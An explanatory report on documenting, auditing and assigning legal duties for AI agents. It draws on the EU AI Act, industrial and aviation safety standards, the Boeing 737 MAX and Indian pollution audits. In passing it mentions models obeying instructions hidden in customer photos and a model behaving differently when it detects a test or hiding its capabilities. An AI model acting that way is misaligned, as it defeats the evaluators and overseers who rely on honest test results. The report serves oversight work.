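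Builders can ask for more information. Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the code's promise that signatories will supply it, normally within 14 days, if a builder needs it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations. Signatories may still protect trade secrets, so the builder of the refund agent should ask a narrow question, such as "How often does version 4.2 obey instructions hidden in photos, and was the filter on?" A signatory would find this much harder to refuse on grounds of secrecy than a request for all the test data.

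The shop may have no right to either set of documents, because a refund agent probably isn't high-risk and the model documents go to the builder. The shop has to get what it needs through its contract. Builders that use an openly released model may not receive the model documents either, because Article 53 exempts such models from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. These builders can still test the model as much as they like.

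### What a system card leaves out

Many developers voluntarily publish a system card, a report on a new model and its safety tests. These cards are public and usually contain test results, which the EU's minimum list for builders lacks. A card that reports how often hidden instructions fooled the model is more useful to the shop than the model's licence or number of parameters.

But developers write these cards largely to explain why they think a model is fit for release, and the shop has to decide whether an agent should make refunds. Even from an excellent card for the model, the shop can't learn:

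- how the model behaves in the builder's software, which can matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed
- how often the finished agent pays the wrong customer
- whether the builder has kept the filters and settings that the developer used in its tests
- how the agent copes with the shop's own customers, products and refund policy
- whether the results still hold after the builder's latest update

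A card could help with some of these. For instance, the developer could run each test with the filter on and off to show builders how much the results depend on it. The card could also state which changes would invalidate the results. The rest of the information has to come from the builder and the shop, so the agent needs its own document.

### How much companies disclose

Few agents have one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could act with little supervision, were publicly available, and needed no software engineering skills. Each agent also had to attract a lot of public interest or come from a prominent or valuable company. The index covers 45 fields of information per agent, using only public sources, and a second person reviewed every entry.

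A review of 30 AI agents found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 fields (17%). Companies were much more open about what their agents do than about how safe those agents are. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

The index covers disclosure, and the researchers didn't test any agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments, so some information may be missing.

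Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so better documentation from those models' three developers would help almost every builder in the index.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the three model families, aren't especially open currently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. All three developers scored in the middle, as did Amazon and Meta. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

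Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, were considerably more open, plausibly because business customers ask for documents before they buy. If so, builders and deployers have more influence than they may think, at least when they ask together. The scores also reflect effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. A company with a high score explains itself well, but that is only weak evidence that its models are safe.

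### Secrecy, misuse and partial disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Detailed test results can reveal how a company trained its model or give rivals weaknesses to cite in sales pitches. Publishing photos that fooled the model can also help criminals commit refund fraud. And if the photos end up in the training data of later models, they become useless as a test.

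These objections are much stronger for the photos than for the conditions of the guarantee. A developer gives away very little by disclosing that it tested only in English and with the filter on. Some conditions point to weaknesses, but a shop can't protect itself from a weakness it doesn't know about, and fraudsters may find it anyway.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that better documentation is in developers' interest. It cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Such records can satisfy outsiders while protecting sensitive details. However, nuclear operators have a long history with insurers and regulators, and a young AI company may not get the same benefits.

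One compromise is staged access, which gives more detail to people who need it more and can keep it safe. The EU's code already does this on a small scale. On its form, developers report a model's exact number of parameters to the EU's AI Office, but only a range to builders. For the refund agent, the developer could publish the overall failure rate and the conditions, give builders the results for each kind of attack under a confidentiality agreement, and show the photos only to outside testers.

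The code goes further for models with systemic risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories should generally give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' work without consent or retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. The main weakness of staged access is that the developer usually decides who gets what, which favours large customers.

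The other compromise is for an independent examiner to see the raw evidence and publish a statement about it. Industrial safety has long worked this way. The examiner studies the manufacturer's confidential designs and writes a report, which usually stays confidential too. Customers get a short certificate and the safety manual.

The 61508 Association warns that anyone can issue a certificate, and that it may cover only a few clauses of the standard or an old version of the software, or give best-case figures. IEC 61508 requires the manual but not a certificate, so a component that has only a certificate doesn't comply. A shop should be equally skeptical of a badge that reads "independently tested against hidden instructions".

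A much better statement would be: "We tried 3,000 photos of our own on version 4.2, with the filter on and messages in English, and the model obeyed none of them." This reveals no photos or training details, and the shop can compare each condition with its own agent. It also makes clear that the examiner chose the photos. The examiner should add the date and the kinds of attack it tried, and repeat the test when version 4.3 comes out. If a model changes every few months, repeating the test may cost too much to be practical, so examiners will need tests they can largely automate.

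## Who may check whose evidence

Whoever checks a developer's evidence needs both independence and inside knowledge, but Thompson noted that the two tend to conflict. Industries that build dangerous machinery have written rules about how independent a checker should be.

### Distance that grows with the stakes

IEC 61508, the industrial standard that requires safety manuals, also requires a functional safety assessment, an investigation that ends in a judgment about whether a system reduces risk enough. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes this from an audit. An auditor checks whether people followed the right procedures. An assessor uses the auditor's findings, but also judges whether the system is safe and whether its requirements were complete. In the refund case, an auditor could confirm that the agent builder ran a thousand trial refunds and kept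 the results, while an assessor should notice that none of the trials involved a gift voucher.

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A function with a higher level must work more reliably because more depends on it. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the scheme for US mines and describes the first three levels by the injury that a failure could cause. The table combines these descriptions with the IEC's rules on assessors, as Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reports them.

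| Level | Likely result of a failure in a mine | Least independent assessor allowed | Preferred assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Injury that needs non-emergency treatment | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Serious injury that needs emergency treatment | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Life-threatening injury | Independent department | Independent organisation |
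| SIL 4 | Not used in the mining guidance | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

An independent person has no part in the work under assessment but may belong to the same department as those who did it. An independent department is separate from every department that did the work. An independent organisation also has its own management and resources. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required For Functional* reproduces an IEC note that allows this organisation to be part of the same company. According to the note, some companies will need outsiders even for the lower levels of independence.

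This favours large companies. A model developer with thousands of employees could set up a separate assessment division and meet the strictest level without using outside assessors. An agent builder with three employees might have to hire an outsider to meet even the least strict level, because all three worked on the agent. The developer's check would still be first-party, however good its assessors were.

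Sammarco and Fries list several factors that can push a company from the least independent assessor towards the preferred one: complexity, a new design, new technology, and a lack of standard designs, experience or service history. Nearly all of these apply to an AI agent. The levels fit the refund agent badly because they concern injuries and the agent's mistakes mostly lose money, but the shop can still match the assessor's independence to the possible loss. A colleague who didn't build the agent could assess it if it can refund at most $50, but the shop should want someone from outside if it can pay suppliers $50,000.

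IEC 61511, the version for process industries such as chemicals, is less strict. Nunns writes in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* that it doesn't tie the assessor's independence to the SIL. He advises companies to decide at the start which standard they will follow. A company that may choose its standard therefore has some choice over how independent its assessor must be.

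The IEC standards also specify who must arrange the assessment. Under IEC 61511, the plant owner must, at minimum, have one carried out before the plant starts up. Yokogawa notes that owners can delegate the work but not the final responsibility, and that some don't know they have it. Putting this duty on the owner makes sense, because the owner suffers the loss if a lenient assessment leads to an explosion. AI developers, by contrast, mostly arrange the checks on their own models. A shop could commission an assessment of its refund agent, but not of the underlying model.

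Assessors can accept a system, reject it, or give it a "qualified acceptance", which means the evidence is insufficient and somebody must supply the rest. Nunns reports that many qualified acceptances arise because owners, whom he calls clients, never formally reviewed and approved key documents, sometimes because they didn't understand their role. He also wants assessors to give advice only if it can't compromise their independence. For example, an assessor who tells the agent builder how to handle gift vouchers will be assessing her own idea the next year.

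An assessment under this scheme covers one system in one use. Sammarco and Fries give the example of a particular make and model of mining machine at a particular mine. The assessor can reuse earlier results but must examine what has changed since. For SIL 3, they strongly recommend a new review every six months. That is slow for an agent that may change every month. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts that did not settle the timing. They ask when an agent needs continuous assurance instead of a single certificate, what evidence should justify recertifying it, and who may suspend or revoke its approval.

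### Independence for selected tasks

For aircraft software, by contrast, only some checks need an independent checker. The guidance is DO-178C, which EASA accepts in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* as a way to show that software meets European rules. DO-178C sets objectives for developing and checking software, and a company must meet more of them if a failure would do more harm. Some are objectives "with independence", which Ansys explains as checks by someone who did not produce the item. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for this software, counts them as follows.

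| Software level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 46% |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 30% |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | 13% |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | – |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, so they differ mainly in how many require a second person to check the evidence. Even at level A, more than half don't require this check.

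The second person can work for the same company and report to the same manager. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* explains that the aim is to stop one misunderstanding from getting into both the software and its tests. Suppose a programmer reads "refund within 30 days" as 30 days from the order, while the shop meant 30 days from delivery. If he also writes the tests, the agent will pass them all. If somebody else writes them, that person might read the rule differently, and the two would then have to ask the shop what it meant.

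LDRA adds that a suitably qualified tool can sometimes take the place of the second person. AI makes this riskier, because a builder that asks one language model to write both the agent's code and the tests may get the same misreading in both, even if different employees typed the two requests. Using another company's model for the tests would help, though two models trained on much the same text may share some misreadings.

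Kierans and colleagues recommend DO-178C to AI developers as an example of third-party validation, but it is only partly that. Although aviation authorities can audit a company's records, the independence DO-178C requires is largely between people within the company. AI developers that copied it would have their work carefully checked by other employees, which would be useful, but not by outsiders.

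Anyone setting requirements for AI agents couldn't copy the numbers in DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, with much confidence. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the standard's reasoning for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They found general agreement that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but little agreement on the specific reasons, and even less on why an objective belonged to a particular level. The 33 objectives that require independence at level A come from long experience with aircraft, and nobody has that experience with agents yet.

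### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Both schemes depend on someone judging the stakes correctly, because that judgment determines how closely others check the evidence. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting the company under review make that judgment.

Under a programme that Congress mandated, manufacturers do part of the certification of new aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes how Boeing employees performed duties that the FAA had delegated. Boeing paid these employees' salaries while they acted for the regulator.

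According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the FAA approved the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, since the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737. The MAX added MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at once from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*).

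The FAA had not understood what MCAS could do. According to a passage from the House investigation quoted by Good Morning America, Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, similarly found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in the work, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

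The FAA relied on Boeing to tell it which parts needed attention, and Boeing had a commercial reason to leave MCAS out. A builder could do the same on a small scale by describing its refund agent as "customer messaging" in a risk assessment. Later checks might then be too light, even if the people doing them were honest.

Delegation wasn't the only cause. Plane & Pilot reports that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, who didn't work for Boeing. Independent experts are of little use if their managers can set aside their findings without explaining why. At Boeing, 39% of the employees who did delegated work and answered a 2016 company survey saw potential "undue pressure", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*.

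The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Its September summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report on* (2020), blames Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". FAA head Stephen Dickson denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could improve. The evidence that the FAA missed the danger is strong, but it is much harder to know whether the FAA would have found it by doing all the work itself. It would have needed many more engineers who knew the aircraft as well as Boeing's did.

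The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. An auditor in the IEC's sense might have passed it, but an assessor would have had to ask whether one sensor was enough.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the FAA a say in which employees may do delegated work. Under the Act, the FAA also may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. Separately, the FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it began sharing that job with Boeing again, in alternating weeks.

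AI regulators will probably have to delegate as well, because they employ few people who can test an advanced model. The lesson from Boeing is that regulators should classify risks themselves and look first at whatever is new. For an agent, that would mean getting the full list of its tools and permissions rather than the builder's opinion of which ones matter.

### Auditors who don't depend on their clients

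A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who reports too many problems. Suppose an auditor earns $100,000 a year from an agent builder and expects to keep the work for five years. Honestly reporting that the agent fails could cost the auditor $500,000. If others would catch a false report only one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to make honesty the better financial choice. If they would catch it nine times in ten, a penalty of about $556,000 would be enough.

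Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way to change these incentives. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit from a private firm. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the bill. With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. The control group kept the old system, and 233 factories got a new one:

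- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory couldn't withhold it.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, without warning the auditors which ones. These repeats are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

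The old system produced largely fictitious results. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers measured the smoke and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution. The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

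This is unusually good evidence, because factories were assigned to the new system at random and the researchers measured pollution as well as paperwork. It doesn't show which changes mattered most, since the factories got nearly all of them together. A country that adopted only the central pool might see a much smaller effect.

Back-checks carry over to AI best. A test of hidden instructions is easier to repeat than a chimney reading, because the examiner can save the photos, the settings and the version of the agent. If an examiner falsifies 10 of 100 test results, someone who repeats 20 of the tests at random has a 90% chance of including at least one of the falsified ones. An agent can give different answers to the same photo, so one mismatch might be due to chance, but several would be hard to attribute to it.

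Payment from a central pool also carries over fairly well. Developers could pay in according to their revenue, and a public body could pay the examiners. Random assignment is harder because only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models thoroughly, whereas Gujarat had plenty of factories and firms that could measure smoke. Drawing lots among three evaluators would do little if one knows about biological weapons, another about hacking and the third about agents. A regulator could choose the evaluator instead, which would still prevent the developer from choosing. Lots would work much better for ordinary products such as refund agents, which have thousands of sellers and potentially hundreds of testing firms.

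The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a legal limit and an agreed way to measure smoke, so an auditor's number was either right or wrong. There is no equivalent limit for how often a model may obey a hidden instruction, and two honest examiners could choose tests of very different difficulty. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, whereas a factory can't detect a smoke measurement and switch to cleaner fuel by itself. Better incentives make examiners more honest but don't improve the tests.

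### Who checks AI developers now

Kierans and colleagues wrote in 2025 that checking the most powerful systems was largely up to the companies themselves or evaluators they had contracted to test the finished product. The EU AI Act changes this less than many people assume.

Article 43 of the Act sets out how the provider of a high-risk system shows that the system conforms. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself. It examines its own quality system and technical documents, then declares that the system complies, with no outside review required before the sale.

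The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. If the provider of such a system has followed official European standards in full, it can either assess the system itself or use a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved. Otherwise it must use a notified body. For AI in products that already need outside approval under EU law, such as many medical devices, the existing assessment also covers the AI requirements.

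A notified body can see the documents and the data that the provider used for training and testing. If that isn't enough, it can ask for access to the trained model. If it refuses a certificate, the provider can't lawfully sell the system in the EU. But the provider usually picks the notified body and pays its fees, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and puts them under the supervision of national authorities. These rules help, but a notified body still has a financial incentive to win the provider's next contract.

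None of this applies yet, and it will probably never apply to the refund agent, so the shop will have to rely on its own trials or pay for an outside check.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the company appoints the outside evaluators of a model with systemic risk. It can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole if few evaluators exist. The evaluators can't stop a release, but an alarming report may still have consequences if the European Commission reads it in time, because the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

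Much of the best outside testing is voluntary. METR, a US non-profit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks and has tested models for several leading developers. It has said it doesn't take payment from them for evaluations, although it accepts free use of their models. But it still depends on developers for early access to new models, which a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to some of the model's reasoning, which most outsiders never see. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition so readers could take it into account.

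The UK AI Security Institute is a government body funded by taxpayers, so no developer can put it out of business. It employs specialists in subjects such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and some developers let it test models before release. But it isn't a regulator, so it can't require these tests or forbid a release.

| Check | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Access | Can it block a release? |
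|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment under Article 43 | Provider | Provider | Everything | Only if the provider blocks itself |
| Notified body under Article 43 | Usually the provider | Provider | Documents and data, and the model if necessary | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Developer | Left to the parties | Enough for the evaluation, including versions with fewer safeguards | No |
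| METR | Developer and METR agree | METR's donors | Varies by agreement | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer and institute agree | UK taxpayers | Varies by agreement | No |

Only the notified body can block a release, but it is the checker most likely to depend on the provider's fees. The two checkers that take no fees can only publish or warn.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, commits the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company could notice a problem during training, long before there is a product to test. But these promises give evaluators no legal power to stop a release, and the companies can withdraw them. If a company also picks and pays the evaluators, they will be in much the same position as Boeing's certifying employees.

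In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that includes an external auditor for each. The Associated Press described it as a way for them to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so the auditors can block a release only if the company has agreed to let them. The accord would be a stronger check if the companies let someone else choose the auditors and published any advice they overruled.

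The 2025 version of California's SB 813, a proposed bill, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who took part would have gained some protection in court. Certification was optional, so a body could refuse a certificate but couldn't block a release. Developers could also choose among the approved bodies. If the bodies competed for customers, the least demanding one might get the most, unless the attorney general checked their work closely.

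AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Companies could still have picked and paid their own auditors, and the bill gave auditors no power over releases. Such a register makes it harder for a bad auditor to start again under a new name. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they reported fictitious smoke readings, so registration alone is unlikely to be enough.

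### Can outsiders do the job?

A common objection is that outsiders know too little about advanced AI to check it. This has some merit, because the developer's staff have worked with the model for months, while an outside evaluator may get a week or two before release. An evaluator who finds no problems may just have run out of time to look.

The objection is strongest for tests of the model, such as checks for whether it is hiding what it can do. But the old system in Gujarat did not lack skill, and skill was not the main thing missing at Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone.

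Getting auditors enough access is often the harder problem. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies will miss a lot. An auditor with access to the model's internal workings can search for weaknesses systematically and retrain the model to see what its safeguards hide. The developer's records can also show which tests the developer ran and dropped. The paper suggests that developers could protect their secrets by having auditors work on site or through a controlled connection.

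Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. Those who oversee developers need the same things. METR has had good information but no authority, while a notified body will have the authority but may get less information than METR does about how a model behaves.

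Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose to state openly how deep an audit went. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with some private information from the company.
- At AAL-2, they see more of the company and take less of what it tells them on trust.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 move towards continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

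Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Auditors can't yet deliver the top level, partly because nobody has developed the necessary techniques. Brundage runs an institute that promotes independent audits, so he has an interest in seeing them spread, but the scheme would also be useful to sceptics. For example, a buyer who saw an AAL-1 rating would know that the auditors had relied on the company for much of their information.

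These assurance levels describe how much the auditors could verify, while the IEC's SILs reflect how much harm a failure could do and determine how independent the assessor must be. An AI regulator would need both, so that a model that could help someone build a weapon gets a deep audit from people the developer didn't choose, and a model that sorts photographs gets much less scrutiny.

All of these checks can fail if they happen too late. Kierans and colleagues point out that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, including to help build the next ones, where regulators can't see them. If a company needs a certificate only before it sells a model, the certificate would come too late to prevent any harm the model did during internal use. The check would have to take place before the company gives the model access to the company's computers.

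## Legal duties of developers and deployers, and how they change hands

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that must get a high-risk system assessed before selling it. But another company can become the provider after the sale, possibly without noticing. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so a better example is an agent that screens job applicants, a use the Act lists as high-risk.

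### What a provider and a deployer owe

Future of Life Institute's *Article 16* lists the provider's duties, and European Commission's *Article 26* lists most of the deployer's.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Meet the Act's requirements on risk management, documentation, logging, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
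| Data | Train and test the system on data of sufficient quality | Ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Choose overseers with enough competence, training, authority and support |
| Before use | Complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the system | Tell workers and their representatives if they will be subject to the system |
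| Logs | Keep those it controls | Keep those it controls for at least six months |
| Problems | Correct the system and inform others | Inform the provider and authorities, and stop using a system that presents a risk |
| People affected | Put its name and contact address on the system | Tell people if the system makes or assists decisions about them |
| Authorities | Demonstrate on request that the system conforms | Cooperate with them |

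Article 16 refers to other articles for detail. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing and data, and a record of who in the company is responsible for what. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its documents for ten years.

The provider effectively sets some of the deployer's duties, because the deployer must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions require recruiters to read every application that the agent rejects, the employer has to arrange it. Instructions can be too strict to follow, so authorities should check for that before they blame the employer.

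Article 26 doesn't expressly require deployers to test a system on their own cases before relying on it. The hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds, which nobody could have known without local tests. An employer must monitor its screening agent, but it can use the agent on real applicants from the first day unless the instructions require a trial.

Some deployers must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6*, this duty under Article 27 covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. It also covers anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as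 examples of public services.

The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. A public hospital that uses an agent to screen nurses must complete the assessment, but an online shop that uses the same agent to screen warehouse workers doesn't have to. This difference is hard to justify from the applicants' point of view, since the same fault can also deny a warehouse worker a job.

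### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws. According to the law's text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

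Many high-risk systems will have even longer, because a system already on the market when the rules start doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling new copies of the same type and model. If the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

If a vendor starts selling its screening agent in November 2027, neither the vendor nor its customers would owe the high-risk duties in December, and an agent that never changed could stay exempt for years. Few agents stay the same for long, but it isn't clear whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change in the agent's design. Vendors will have an incentive to say that it doesn't, because their agents would then stay exempt.

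The Omnibus left Articles 16 and 26 as they were, but it did change some duties:

- Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. This duty isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it covers the shop with the refund agent.
- Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler forms of technical documentation, and somewhat larger ones can too.
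- Deployers that owe a rights assessment can reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office will prepare a questionnaire to help them.
- Article 25, on how duties pass between companies, now states more precisely what the original provider must hand over.

The law also lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and they follow strict safeguards. The original Act allowed only providers to do this. An employer could therefore gather evidence on whether its agent rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than others, although the new rule doesn't require it to.

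A provider may conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though it falls under a listed use, for instance because it only performs a narrow clerical task. Freshfields (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to exempt such providers from registering their systems, but the final law kept a lighter form of registration. Authorities checking providers can therefore use the register to find those that have classified their systems as not high-risk.

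### How another company becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following, as European Commission's *Article 25* sets out:

1. It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
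3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The first act, rebranding, requires no technical work. A recruitment agency that buys a screening tool and sells it under its own name becomes the provider. It is less clear whether a name used only inside a company counts. Standard Intelligence's *Provider deployer distinction* describes rebranding as offering the system to others under one's own identity. But Article 25 has no such condition, and the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that puts a system into service under its own name. An employer that calls a purchased agent "Anna from HR" may therefore become its provider, and should probably choose another name.

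The rule on names applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. For example, the agency and the original maker can agree that the maker will do the conformity assessment. The agency would still be unwise to assume that such a contract protects it from the authorities, since a company can remain answerable for work it delegates.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after the sale that the original provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

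Suppose an employer retrains a screening tool on its own hiring decisions from the past ten years. This could easily make the tool less accurate or more biased, so the employer becomes the provider if the maker never planned for retraining. But if the maker planned for it, tested how much retraining customers could do and included those limits in its assessment, an employer that stays within them remains a deployer. The same approach would suit agents. A vendor could assess its agent with a list of 20 tools, and customers could then connect any of them without taking on the vendor's duties.

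This definition fits less well if nobody decides to make the change. An agent might save notes that gradually alter how it ranks applicants, or install a new tool to finish a task. Article 25 applies to a party that makes a modification, and an agent can't be a party. That party is most plausibly the employer that let the agent install tools, but the vendor may have switched that ability on by default. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities in the value chain. Until those guidelines appear, vendors and customers would be wise to agree in their contracts on who is responsible for such changes.

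### What the original provider still owes

Once another company becomes the provider, the original one stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". It keeps its duties for the copies that other customers use. It must also give the new provider the information, technical access and other assistance needed to comply. The Omnibus added three examples: technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

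These are much the same things the shop would want from the maker of its refund agent. A new provider that has them can test the system properly, though the original provider may still protect its trade secrets.

Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information and help the provider will get. The rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made breaches of either duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Its recitals explain most of the other changes but give no reason for this one.

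But the original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of sale might be enough. The Omnibus made the duty more demanding and added a fine, which gave providers a stronger reason to include that sentence.

The exemption is badly drafted because its wording ("shall not apply") covers the whole paragraph, including the rule that the original provider stops being the provider. Under a literal reading, a vendor that forbids high-risk uses would remain the provider when a customer ignored the ban, which would punish the vendor for being careful. The exemption probably covers only cooperation and documents, since the rest of the sentence mentions nothing else.

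### Modifying a general-purpose model

The Act also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as giving documentation to companies that build on those models. An employer that retrains the model inside its agent might take on these duties as well.

According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is hard to measure, so the Commission uses computing power as a guide. Under the threshold described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

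Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the original model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, or 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The employer now retrains the whole model on 50,000 old job applications of 1,000 tokens each. This takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.003% of the threshold. The employer would need about 1.7 billion applications to reach the threshold.

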